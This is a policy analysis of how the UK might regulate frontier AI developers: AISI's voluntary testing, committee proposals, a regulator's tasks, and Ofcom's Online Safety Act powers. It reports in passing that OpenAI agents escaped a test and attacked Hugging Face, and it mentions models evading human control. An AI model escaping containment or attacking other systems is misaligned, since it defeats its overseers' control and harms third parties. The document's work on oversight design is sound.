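# Giving frontier AI oversight to Ofcom or another existing UK regulator

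## The decision and how it arose

The United Kingdom has no regulator for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A government institute tests those models when the developers agree to it, and sector regulators deal with AI once it is used in a bank, a hospital or a social network. If Parliament creates statutory oversight of the developers, it will also have to decide whether to give the job to a new body for AI alone or to an existing regulator such as Ofcom, which covers broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety.

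Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build directly on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few firms that make such models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee distinguished frontier models, which can serve many purposes and whose full potential is still unclear, from conventional tools, which perform a specific task. The most capable models change over time, so a law that named today's models would soon cover the wrong ones. And because the models are general-purpose, the regulator of any one sector deals with only part of what a model can do.

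### Testing by consent

The government institute is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, suggest fixes to the developer and report their findings to ministers. By April 2026 they had tested over 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An Associated Press report on WSOC-TV's website put the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, which would give AISI about $80 million.

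All of this depends on the developers' consent. AISI can ask for a model and recommend a change, but a developer can legally decline the request or ignore the recommendation. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq in September 2026 said that Anthropic had decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. The account is second-hand and gives no reasons from the company, but AISI had no power to require the test.

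Voluntary cooperation has still produced a good deal. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters that the UK's access to frontier models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports* in August 2026. He had also told Parliament in April that AISI's findings led developers to change models before deployment. This is the government's assessment of its own institute, and it covers a period when the leading companies mostly wanted to cooperate, so it does not show what would happen with a company that did not.

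A regulator can penalise a company for refusing to provide information. In September 2026, Ofcom announced a £700,000 fine on an online pornography provider that had no age checks, and a further £30,000 fine because the company had failed to respond to an information notice, which is a legally binding demand for documents, data or answers (Ofcom, 2026, *Porn site deploys age checks*). A frontier developer would hardly notice £30,000, but Ofcom could penalise the failure to respond separately from the missing age checks, while AISI has no power to penalise a company for not responding.

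### What makes a regulator statutory

A UK regulator is statutory when an Act of Parliament gives it its job. The Act imposes duties, which set out what the regulator must try to achieve and which a court can enforce. It also grants powers, such as issuing information notices and fines, and a regulator that exceeds them acts unlawfully. The law also determines how the regulator is funded, which may be through a government grant or a levy on the firms it regulates, and how independent it is of ministers.

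Ofcom shows how that distance works in practice. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026) explains that, under the Office of Communications Act 2002, the Secretary of State for culture appoints Ofcom's chair and most of the non-executive members of its board. Ofcom must send its annual report and accounts to the Secretary of State, who lays the report before Parliament. The accounts also go to the Comptroller and Auditor General, Parliament's auditor. So a minister has a large say in who runs Ofcom, but Ofcom decides whether to fine a particular company.

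The distance varies between regulators. In the same list of public bodies, DCMS marks Ofcom and the Information Commission (the data protection regulator, formerly the Information Commissioner's Office) as directly accountable to Parliament. It marks the Gambling Commission and the new Independent Football Regulator as directly accountable to the department. All four are statutory, so whoever writes an AI law would have to decide how independent the regulator should be, even after deciding to make it statutory.

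No Act of Parliament establishes AISI. Ministers can rename it, move it or change its work by their own decision, and they have already renamed and moved it. They also moved responsibility for Ofcom between departments in the same reshuffle of July 2026, but Ofcom's duties and powers did not change, because they are set out in legislation that only Parliament can rewrite.

### Point-of-use regulation and the promised bill

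The UK initially chose not to have a frontier AI regulator, and the delay in creating one came later. Point-of-use regulation is the UK policy of regulating AI where it is applied, through that sector's regulator, rather than where the model is made. Sunak's government set it out in a March 2023 white paper, which proposed no AI regulator and no immediate new law. Existing regulators were to use their existing powers to apply five shared principles, including safety and transparency. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with a bank's lending software, and the medicines regulator would deal with a diagnostic tool.

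This makes sense because a bad loan decision and a missed tumour have little in common, and the people who understand each already work for the relevant regulator. It works less well when one company trains one model and sells it into every sector. A fault in the model then appears in many places at once, and each regulator sees only the part in its own field. Some existing law already applies to the developer. The Information Commission told Reuters that it has regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, as ITPro noted. But that supervision concerns personal data, which excludes most of what AISI tests for.

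In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised to fill the gap with binding legislation for the handful of firms that develop the most powerful models. It repeated the commitment in that July's King's Speech, which lists the laws a government intends to pass. Ministers made the promise most clearly in January 2025, when they responded to a Commons committee's report on AI governance. They agreed that the country needed AI-specific legislation, said they would shortly consult on binding rules, and committed to putting AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

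The undertaking on AISI was weaker than it sounds, because its stated aim was to strengthen the institute's *voluntary* collaboration with developers. Even with its own Act, AISI could still have had no right to demand a model from a developer. The binding rules would have needed an enforcer, and the consultation was the natural place to propose one.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the technology department, replied that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by expert regulators, and did not mention the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By September, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that a year of Labour government had produced neither a bill nor the expected consultation. It also cited YouGov polling in which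 nearly four in five Britons supported creating an AI regulator and three-quarters backed statutory powers for AISI. Such polls are decent evidence that people want somebody in charge, but they don't reliably show which institution it should be.

In April 2026 Narayan, then a junior minister, answered another question, about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use and described AISI's collaboration with companies, but did not address the merits of a requirement. The ministers' words, "most" and "vast majority", allow for exceptions, and the government had promised in January 2025 to legislate for one, the most powerful models. In these answers, neither minister withdrew or repeated that promise.

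A new parliamentary session opened in May 2026, still without a government AI bill. Another King's Speech was unlikely before late 2027, according to the commentary on Mondaq. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a Private Member's Bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The bill defined superintelligence by its capacity to cause serious damage to the UK's security. Such bills rarely become law without government support, which Sobel's did not have.

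### The position in December 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had held AI policy, AISI and online safety together. The Straits Times, in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, described a merger with the business department. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, shows a wider scattering:

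- AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI, sits beside them in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.
- Telecoms, media and online safety went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).
- Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

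The Cabinet Office, then, is AISI's sponsor, the department that answers for it within government. Ofcom's sponsor is DCMS, whose own list of September 2026 records the transfer from DSIT in July and does not include AISI. (AISI's website is a poor guide here. The page for de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 30 November, still placed the institute in DSIT, four months after the announcement that abolished it.)

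Until July, one Secretary of State was responsible for both Ofcom and AISI. Now two departments would need to agree to any plan that gave Ofcom frontier AI functions and had AISI supply the testing. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that Narayan, whom Burnham promoted to attend Cabinet, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department. Neither department sponsors Ofcom. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had regarded the creation of DSIT as a rare well-considered reorganisation because it brought related policy areas together.

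Ministers' language on regulation has shifted since the summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In August Narayan told Reuters that he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if that came to seem the right approach. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By 12 October he was saying "We will legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In the same statement he told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. This was advice, because no minister had the power to stop them.

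It is harder to judge how united the government was. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers as struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Two parliamentary committees asked for a new regulator that autumn, but the government did not commit to creating one. In a commentary piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) claimed that ministers had tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

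On 30 November Burnham made AI the main news of his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs. He read from a letter that AISI's directors had sent him the day before. According to the transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also told the MPs that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier.

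Burnham then set out four principles to start an international conversation. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories. Finally, AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister added that people in the laboratories had themselves said intervention was needed.

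At home, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers that settles policy across departments. It can decide that the government will introduce a bill, but it has no authority over companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also listed £500 million from the Budget for several purposes, including frontier AI testing and cyber defences, without a separate figure for AISI. The announcement named no new regulator or AI bill. The government asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so testing remains voluntary. Burnham had acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as the technology develops, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

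If Parliament legislates, it has roughly four options for who oversees frontier AI. It can create a new body with a board, staff and powers for AI alone. It can add the job to the present work of one existing regulator, the "host regulator", for which the main candidates are Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Information Commission. It can divide the functions among several regulators, perhaps coordinated through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where those three and the Financial Conduct Authority already meet voluntarily. Or it can keep the work inside government and give legal powers to AISI, or to a minister who acts on AISI's advice. It can also combine these options, for example by giving the powers to a regulator that relies on AISI for testing.

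## The tasks of a frontier AI regulator and the case for a new one

Whether a new body or an existing regulator would oversee frontier AI better depends on the tasks involved. Assessing a safety report takes different staff and powers from stopping a training run over a weekend, and a regulator that is good at assessing reports could be very bad at stopping training runs.

### What the MPs found missing

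The most detailed official account of the job comes from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which published its report on 18 November 2026. The MPs identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No public body has a legal right of access to models.
3. Developers do not need independent verification of their safety claims.
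4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on the use of models inside the company before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. No public body can restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone copy and run it).
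9. Liability is unclear and people who suffer harm lack good routes to redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A regulator could not close all of these gaps. Courts decide who pays damages, for example, and employment law protects an engineer who loses her job after raising a concern. The MPs thought no single approach was enough, so they also wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal offences for misusing models and an international convention.

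Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies apply different safety thresholds, and each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking up. Outsiders therefore have little way of finding out whether a company has lied about a model, though none of this shows that one has.

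The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator separate from AISI. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. Companies might show less to scientists who could fine them. That is a decent argument for separating testing from enforcement, but it doesn't settle whether the enforcer should be new, since Ofcom is already separate from AISI. The Society for Computers & Law's account of the recommendations mentions no existing regulator as a candidate and gives no reason for rejecting one.

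### Seven tasks

**Deciding which developers the law covers.** The committee wants obligations on developers of "designated" high-risk systems, so someone must decide which systems qualify. Other legislatures have mostly used computing power. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's frontier AI law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for capability. Engineers find ways to achieve the same capability with less training, and a developer can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more time to reason. An Act would therefore need a definition that someone can update, and the regulator would need to question companies that might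 qualify as well as those that already do. Designating one firm could take weeks, but changing the definition would take months because companies near the threshold would have strong reasons to contest it.

**Obtaining access to models.** The regulator has to run a model to test it, so an information notice is not enough. It sometimes needs a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question doesn't show whether the model could answer it. The statute would have to give the regulator a right to this access, including to models that the company has not released. The regulator also has to keep the models secure while it holds or tests them. It needs access quickly, because a company may finish a model only shortly before it wants to sell it, and a three-month legal dispute over the terms would delay the test until after release.

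**Requiring independent verification.** The committee wants developers to substantiate their claims and give outside evaluators meaningful access. UK financial regulators already use a similar tool, the skilled person report, which an outside expert writes and the regulated firm pays for. An assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to please the client. A regulator can reduce this risk by approving or appointing the assessor itself, but it then needs staff who can tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. The committee also wants material changes in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger reassessment. Companies update models every few weeks, so most of the workload would depend on how "material" is defined.

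**Receiving incident reports.** The law has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it and by when. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The MPs also want reports of near misses. These are valuable because nobody has been hurt yet, but companies are likely to under-report them for the same reason. A protected channel for employees would help the regulator check whether a company's reports are complete. The regulator would also need duty staff outside office hours and good contacts in the security services, so that it could respond quickly if agents escaped a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July.

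A frontier AI regulator could set risk thresholds or apply them. A threshold is a line beyond which a developer must add safeguards or stop, for example when a model can give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. Deciding where to set it is a political choice about how much risk to tolerate for what benefit. Whoever applies it must then make a technical judgement about whether a particular model has crossed it, usually from incomplete and sometimes contradictory tests.

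The committee gives the political choice to ministers. The campaign group ControlAI would instead create an AI Security Board within a regulator, which would define thresholds for licensing and could order the shutdown of a model. Companies would find it harder to lobby a board through the Treasury, and the board could act without waiting for a Cabinet discussion. But its members would decide what risks 70 million people should run, and voters couldn't remove them. The committee's arrangement seems better in that respect, but ministers who want AI investment could avoid setting any threshold, which would leave the regulator with nothing to enforce. Parliament could guard against this by including in the Act a deadline, or a default threshold that applies until ministers choose another. Some of the technical material may be published anyway, because the Prime Minister's Office announced that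 AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

**Pausing training or release.** The committee asked for power to pause high-risk training and testing, to delay or prohibit deployment, and to suspend services whose risks cannot be controlled. A regulator could forbid a release in Britain, or order a company to switch off a service for British customers and check the same day whether it had complied. Pausing training would be much harder, because most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. A British order might bind Google DeepMind's work in London, but the regulator's only real means of stopping a training run in Texas would be to threaten the developer's access to the British market.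 Once a company has published a model's weights, an order to stop cannot recall the copies.

There is still a reason to let the regulator order a pause before release. Byrne told the Prime Minister on 30 November that the urgent debate of the past month concerned companies beginning to use AI to improve AI without humans in the loop. That danger could arise inside a company months before it sells anything, so a regulator with power only over releases would act too late. But a mistaken pause would be very costly, so the regulator's order should be an interim one that takes effect at once and lapses within days unless the regulator justifies it. A tribunal should be able to hear an appeal just as quickly.

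**Punishing breaches** is the most ordinary of the tasks. The regulator investigates, gives the company a chance to respond, decides, and defends the decision in court, which can take years. Fines have to be large enough to matter to companies with revenues in the tens of billions. The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Punishment also interferes with incident reporting, because a company that expects a fine for every incident it reports will report fewer. Aviation authorities deal with this by treating honestly reported incidents more leniently than concealed ones, and an AI law could do the same.

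| Task | Legal power needed | Skill needed | Speed of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which developers the law covers | A definition that ministers or the regulator can update; information notices to firms that may qualify | Measuring computing power and capability; law | Weeks for one firm, months for a new definition |
| Obtain access to models | A right to test models, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards | Model testing; secure handling | Days |
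| Require independent verification | Orders for outside assessments at the developer's expense; approval of assessors | Judging assessors and their methods | Weeks, before release |
| Receive incident reports | A duty to report incidents and near misses by a deadline; protection for employees who report | Sorting urgent reports from minor ones; cyber security | Hours |
| Set or apply risk thresholds | Ministerial regulations to set them; a regulator's power to decide that a model has crossed one | Turning uncertain test results into a judgement of risk | Months to set, days to apply |
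| Pause training or release | Interim orders with immediate effect; a fast appeal | Engineering judgement; preparing evidence for a tribunal | Hours to days |
| Punish breaches | Fines linked to worldwide revenue; enforcement through the courts | Investigation and litigation | Months or years |

The speeds are rough estimates based on how quickly the harm or the release might happen, and no committee has proposed them as legal deadlines. Adding up a candidate's scores across the rows would be a mistake because the tasks depend on one another. A regulator that cannot get access to a model has no good basis for finding that it crossed a threshold, and without that finding a pause would probably not survive an appeal. A regulator that is excellent at issuing fines but poor at getting access would mostly fine companies for paperwork failures.

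### A regulator for all of AI

Two months before the MPs reported, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, had proposed a regulator with a much larger remit. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out on 14 September, after an inquiry that lasted more than a year and received over 70 written submissions. The committee was concerned with sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, software that flags workers for discipline, and facial recognition in public places. It found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, and that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability down to the businesses that use their systems.

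The human rights committee recommended a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a single, independent statutory body that would be the central point of contact for concerns about AI, oversee AI firms and monitor harms. It could set codes of practice and transparency requirements, and impose sanctions. The law would place few requirements on low-risk systems and more on high-risk ones. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with the extent depending on their role and the seriousness of the risk. Some uses would be illegal. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on emotion inference, the use of software that supposedly reads people's feelings.

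If a warehouse used a simple scoring program to pick out slow workers for discipline, the human rights committee's regulator would cover both the warehouse and the company that wrote the program. A frontier regulator would cover neither, because the program is far less capable than frontier AI. The committee's regulator would deal with many thousands of organisations and need staff who understand discrimination, policing and employment, while a frontier regulator would deal with perhaps ten companies and need staff who understand how large models fail.

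The two remits overlap on frontier AI. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists risks beyond human control among those in the human rights committee's report, with the OpenAI incident in July as evidence. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* also objects that regulators cannot test systems before release or block dangerous ones. So the larger body would have the frontier tasks too, among a great many others. There is a fair chance they would get too little attention, because complaints about hiring software and benefit decisions would arrive every day, while a dangerous training run might come up once a year.

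Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, said in the same press notice that the single regulator should "set policy" as well as enforce it. That is hard to reconcile with the other committee's view that ministers should decide which risks are acceptable. The two committees have asked for different institutions and disagree about who should be in charge of policy, so a minister could not simply accept both sets of recommendations.

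A whole-economy regulator would also overlap much more with existing regulators. According to the witness list in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), officials from Ofcom and the data protection regulator gave evidence in February, along with the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Each of these bodies already does part of what the new regulator would do, so Parliament would have to move powers away from them or let two regulators act on the same complaint. A frontier-only body would take much less power from existing regulators, because nobody can now demand an unreleased model.

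### Earlier designs

Parliament's committees have not always wanted a new regulator. In May 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024) endorsed working through existing regulators, provided that the next government was ready to legislate quickly if they lacked powers. The committee was already worried about reports that the new AI Safety Institute could not get some models for testing before release, and it proposed naming the companies that refused. It also called an extra £10 million for sector regulators "clearly insufficient" compared with what developers could spend. By the autumn of 2026 two other committees had concluded that publicity and modest grants were not enough.

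Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the best-known bill on the subject, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in 2023 and again in 2025. It would have created an AI Authority that was closer to a coordinator. The Authority would have made sure that existing regulators took account of AI, and it would have aligned their approaches and looked for gaps between them. It would also have accredited independent auditors, and businesses that develop or use AI would have had to allow their audits. This would have covered much of independent verification, one of the seven tasks, but the Authority's listed functions did not include testing an unreleased model or stopping a release.

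Even a coordinating body has opponents. In a Lords debate that Holmes secured in June 2026, Lord Harper, a Conservative, said that he did not support a single AI regulator and preferred existing regulators to adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is the same point-of-use policy, which does not address models that no one has yet put into a product.

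Other proposals focus on frontier AI. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reports a call for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and step in when harms appear. The Tony Blair Institute wants a narrow bill on frontier safety that ministers can implement in stages. The bill would delegate technical details such as thresholds, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats, because they change too quickly to fix in an Act of Parliament.

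If Parliament delegates decisions to a regulator, it must choose how specific the law should be. It could enact a broad principle, such as that a developer must keep the risk of catastrophic misuse acceptably low, and let the regulator judge each case. The statutory duty to prevent harm that the MPs want would work roughly like this. Or it could require developers to run a particular test and submit the results 30 days before release. A precise rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it may be obsolete within a year, and a model can pass the required test and still be dangerous. A principle lasts longer but is much harder for the regulator to apply, because its staff must be able to tell leading engineers that their precautions aren't good enough and defend that judgement in court. Frontier AI changes so fast that some reliance on principles looks unavoidable, so the regulator's expertise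 matters more than it would under precise rules.

### Whether the regulator should be new

The main argument for a new body is that it would give frontier AI more consistent attention. A board that exists only to oversee frontier AI will discuss it at every meeting. In a larger regulator, the subject competes with others for the chief executive's time, which often goes to whatever is in the newspapers that week. This matters most for incidents and pauses, when someone senior has to understand the problem within hours.

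The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which has regulated British fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991, offers some support for having a specialist regulator. In 2010 the coalition government planned to abolish it and pass most of its work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes. Most respondents to a consultation objected, and in 2013 ministers decided to keep the Authority. People who dealt with it evidently thought its expertise would suffer inside a general regulator. But the Authority licenses domestic clinics that cannot move abroad, so its survival is weaker evidence of how a small regulator would manage with OpenAI.

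Supporters also argue that a new body would make accountability clearer, because if a dangerous model were released, everyone would know who should have stopped it. The MPs want the public to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and with what right of challenge, and who acts when a company breaches them. But their design divides the work between ministers, AISI and a regulator, and it would do so whether or not the regulator was new. After a failure, the regulator could blame ministers for setting the threshold too high, and ministers could blame AISI for misleading evidence. Dividing the duties clearly in the Act would do more for accountability than creating a new body.

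Another argument for a new regulator is that existing ones act under statutes Parliament wrote for other subjects, such as communications services, markets and personal data, and their powers attach to those things. A new Act could start from the model and its training. But this is a reason for new powers, whoever holds them, because Parliament could write the same definitions and powers into law and give them to Ofcom. Ofcom's existing duties and habits would be harder to shed, and those may well matter.

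Critics of a new body point to duplication. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues for intervening at the model itself because a model can cause harms such as starting sexual conversations with children, helping someone to hack a bank, and evading human control altogether. His remedies run from better safeguards to blocking some models from being built. On the first of these harms, a new regulator would conflict with an existing one. Ofcom might want a chatbot company to change its service while the new regulator wanted the developer to change the underlying model, and a company that was both could receive two sets of orders. There is far less overlap on biological weapons or loss of control, so duplication is a serious objection to a regulator covering the whole economy but a fairly mild one to a narrow frontier regulator.

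A new regulator's small size is a bigger problem. A body that regulates ten companies still needs a board, lawyers, security and a payroll department, and one long court case against a rich developer could occupy most of its senior staff. Companies would also keep releasing models while it was being set up. A large existing regulator already has lawyers and can move staff between teams.

A small regulator that oversees only a few firms may also become dependent on them. It learns most of what it knows from the companies, and its best staff can double their salaries by joining one. If a levy funds the regulator, the departure of a single large company from the British market could cause a budget shortfall. A host regulator with thousands of other firms would be financially safer, but its AI team would still get its information from the same ten companies and lose staff to them. Housing the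 team in a larger regulator would therefore only partly reduce the dependence.

The companies' own support doesn't settle the matter. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* notes that OpenAI now favours mandatory safety requirements for the largest developers, including independent assessments and rules on when development should slow or stop. It also notes that rich companies can absorb expensive testing more easily than smaller rivals, so OpenAI may sincerely support these requirements and still benefit from them. A regulator should therefore be designed so that the cost of compliance rises with a model's capability, and a start-up with a modest model does not pay for a regime meant for its largest competitors.

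In his September letter to the MPs, Narayan did not rule out either answer. He wrote only that ministers were examining how "our existing institutions and regulatory framework" need to respond.

### Would regulation keep models out of Britain?

Some people object to any frontier regulator, new or existing, because companies might release their models in Britain later or not at all. The UK is a much smaller market than the United States. If a British launch requires an extra month of testing and legal work, a company with limited staff may well launch elsewhere first and in Britain when it has time. British firms would go without the better model in the meantime. If the model is good at finding software flaws, hospitals and banks would also have to wait to use it to fix theirs, while attackers abroad would face no such delay.

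Such delays have happened. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the UK or the EU until the end of February 2025, almost twelve weeks later. The UK had no frontier regulator then, so one cannot have caused the delay. The cause may have been existing data protection and online safety law, or OpenAI's commercial reasons.

The release of Anthropic's Claude chatbot makes the inference even harder. Anthropic opened it to the British public in July 2023 and to the EU in May 2024. Britain got it ten months earlier even though the EU's AI Act was not yet in force and data protection law was nearly the same in both places. Perhaps the company expected gentler enforcement in Britain, or found one English-speaking country easier to serve than the EU's 27 member states.

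These two products don't establish an average delay. To measure the effect properly, a researcher would record when each major model was first released anywhere, subtract that date from its release date in each country, and compare the delays before and after each country's rules changed. The researcher would have to count models that were never released in a country, or the data would omit the worst cases. They would also need to separate consumer apps from access for software developers, because companies often release the two at different times. Even then, the companies' reasons would remain private, and a delay that follows a new law isn't necessarily caused by it.

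The economic loss from a delay is easy to exaggerate. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drawing on OECD estimates, put the potential gain from AI at up to £38 billion of additional output a year, but that figure depends on adoption across the economy over a decade. A company that waits two months for one new model can keep using the old one or buy a competitor's, so it loses only the new model's advantage over those alternatives. The committee also believes that stronger safeguards would increase adoption, because businesses will not rely on systems they distrust. This is plausible, especially for small firms that cannot test a model themselves, but it is a prediction, and nobody has shown that the gain from extra adoption would outweigh the loss from delays.

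How much a regulator delays releases depends largely on whether companies must wait for its approval. Under a notification system, the developer tells the regulator about a planned release and hands over the model, which is tested while the company finishes its own preparations. The launch date need not move unless the testers find a problem. Under an approval system, the company cannot launch until the regulator agrees, so every vacancy and backlog at the regulator delays access for British users. Parliament could require approval only for models that cross a high threshold and notification for the rest. Either a new body or an existing regulator could run that arrangement, and either would cause needless delays if it started work without enough testers.

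## Ofcom's powers and how far they reach into AI

Ofcom is the existing regulator most people would think of first, because it already enforces the Online Safety Act against companies that also develop frontier models. Google and Meta run large online services as well as AI laboratories, and Elon Musk controls both X and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes the chatbot Grok. Parliament gave Ofcom strong powers over these companies, but designed those powers for services where people post and search for things. They have much less effect on the model behind a service.

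### How the Online Safety Act works

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. Under section 3, a service is user-to-user if one user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. Facebook and a small hobby forum both qualify. Section 4 extends the Act to foreign services that have links with the UK, for example because many people there use them, even if the company has no UK office.

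**Risk assessment.** Section 9 requires the provider of a user-to-user service to assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and how the design of the service affects that risk. Section 10 requires the provider to take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. Search services have similar duties under sections 26 and 27. Providers do the assessments themselves and must repeat them before making a significant change to the service.

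That last requirement is the closest the Act comes to control before release. In October 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Meta had properly assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. The feature lets users share content that disappears after viewing. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Investigation Puts Pre-launch Risk Assessments In The Spotlight* (2026) treats the case as a reminder that companies must think about safety before launch. But Meta didn't need Ofcom's approval to launch, and Ofcom began asking questions only after the feature was in use.

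A company that assesses its own risks can also leave out inconvenient ones. The EU's Digital Services Act requires similar assessments from very large platforms, and X has published three annual reports under it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of these reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, although X had built the chatbot into its service.

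Under section 41, Ofcom writes codes of practice that recommend safety measures. A provider that adopts the measures is treated as complying with the relevant duty (section 49). It may take a different approach, but must be able to justify it. In late November 2026, Ofcom proposed code changes that would require services to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report that they were shared without consent. The changes give effect to an Act passed seven months earlier, and the consultation runs until 20 January 2027. This pace is reasonable for rules about images, but developers may update a frontier model several times in that period.

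**Information notices.** Section 100 lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work. It can send a notice to the provider of a regulated service, to businesses linked to that service, or to anyone else it believes has or could obtain the information, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). It can also require a provider to let Ofcom staff watch the service's algorithms working in real time, including during a test.

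Meta, X and TikTok challenged such notices in the High Court and lost on 30 October 2026. The judges held that Ofcom decides what information it requires, and that a court will interfere with that assessment only if it is irrational. A court will decide for itself whether a notice is proportionate, but it needs evidence to find that one is not. The companies cited heavy compliance costs without showing how much the notices added to what the Act already required them to spend. Their size did not help their case, because a service's size creates the risks that Ofcom monitors.

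**Skilled person reports.** Section 104 lets Ofcom get a report from an outside expert when it suspects a provider has broken its duties, or wants to understand the risk that the provider will. Ofcom can appoint the expert itself or require the provider to appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The provider pays in either case.

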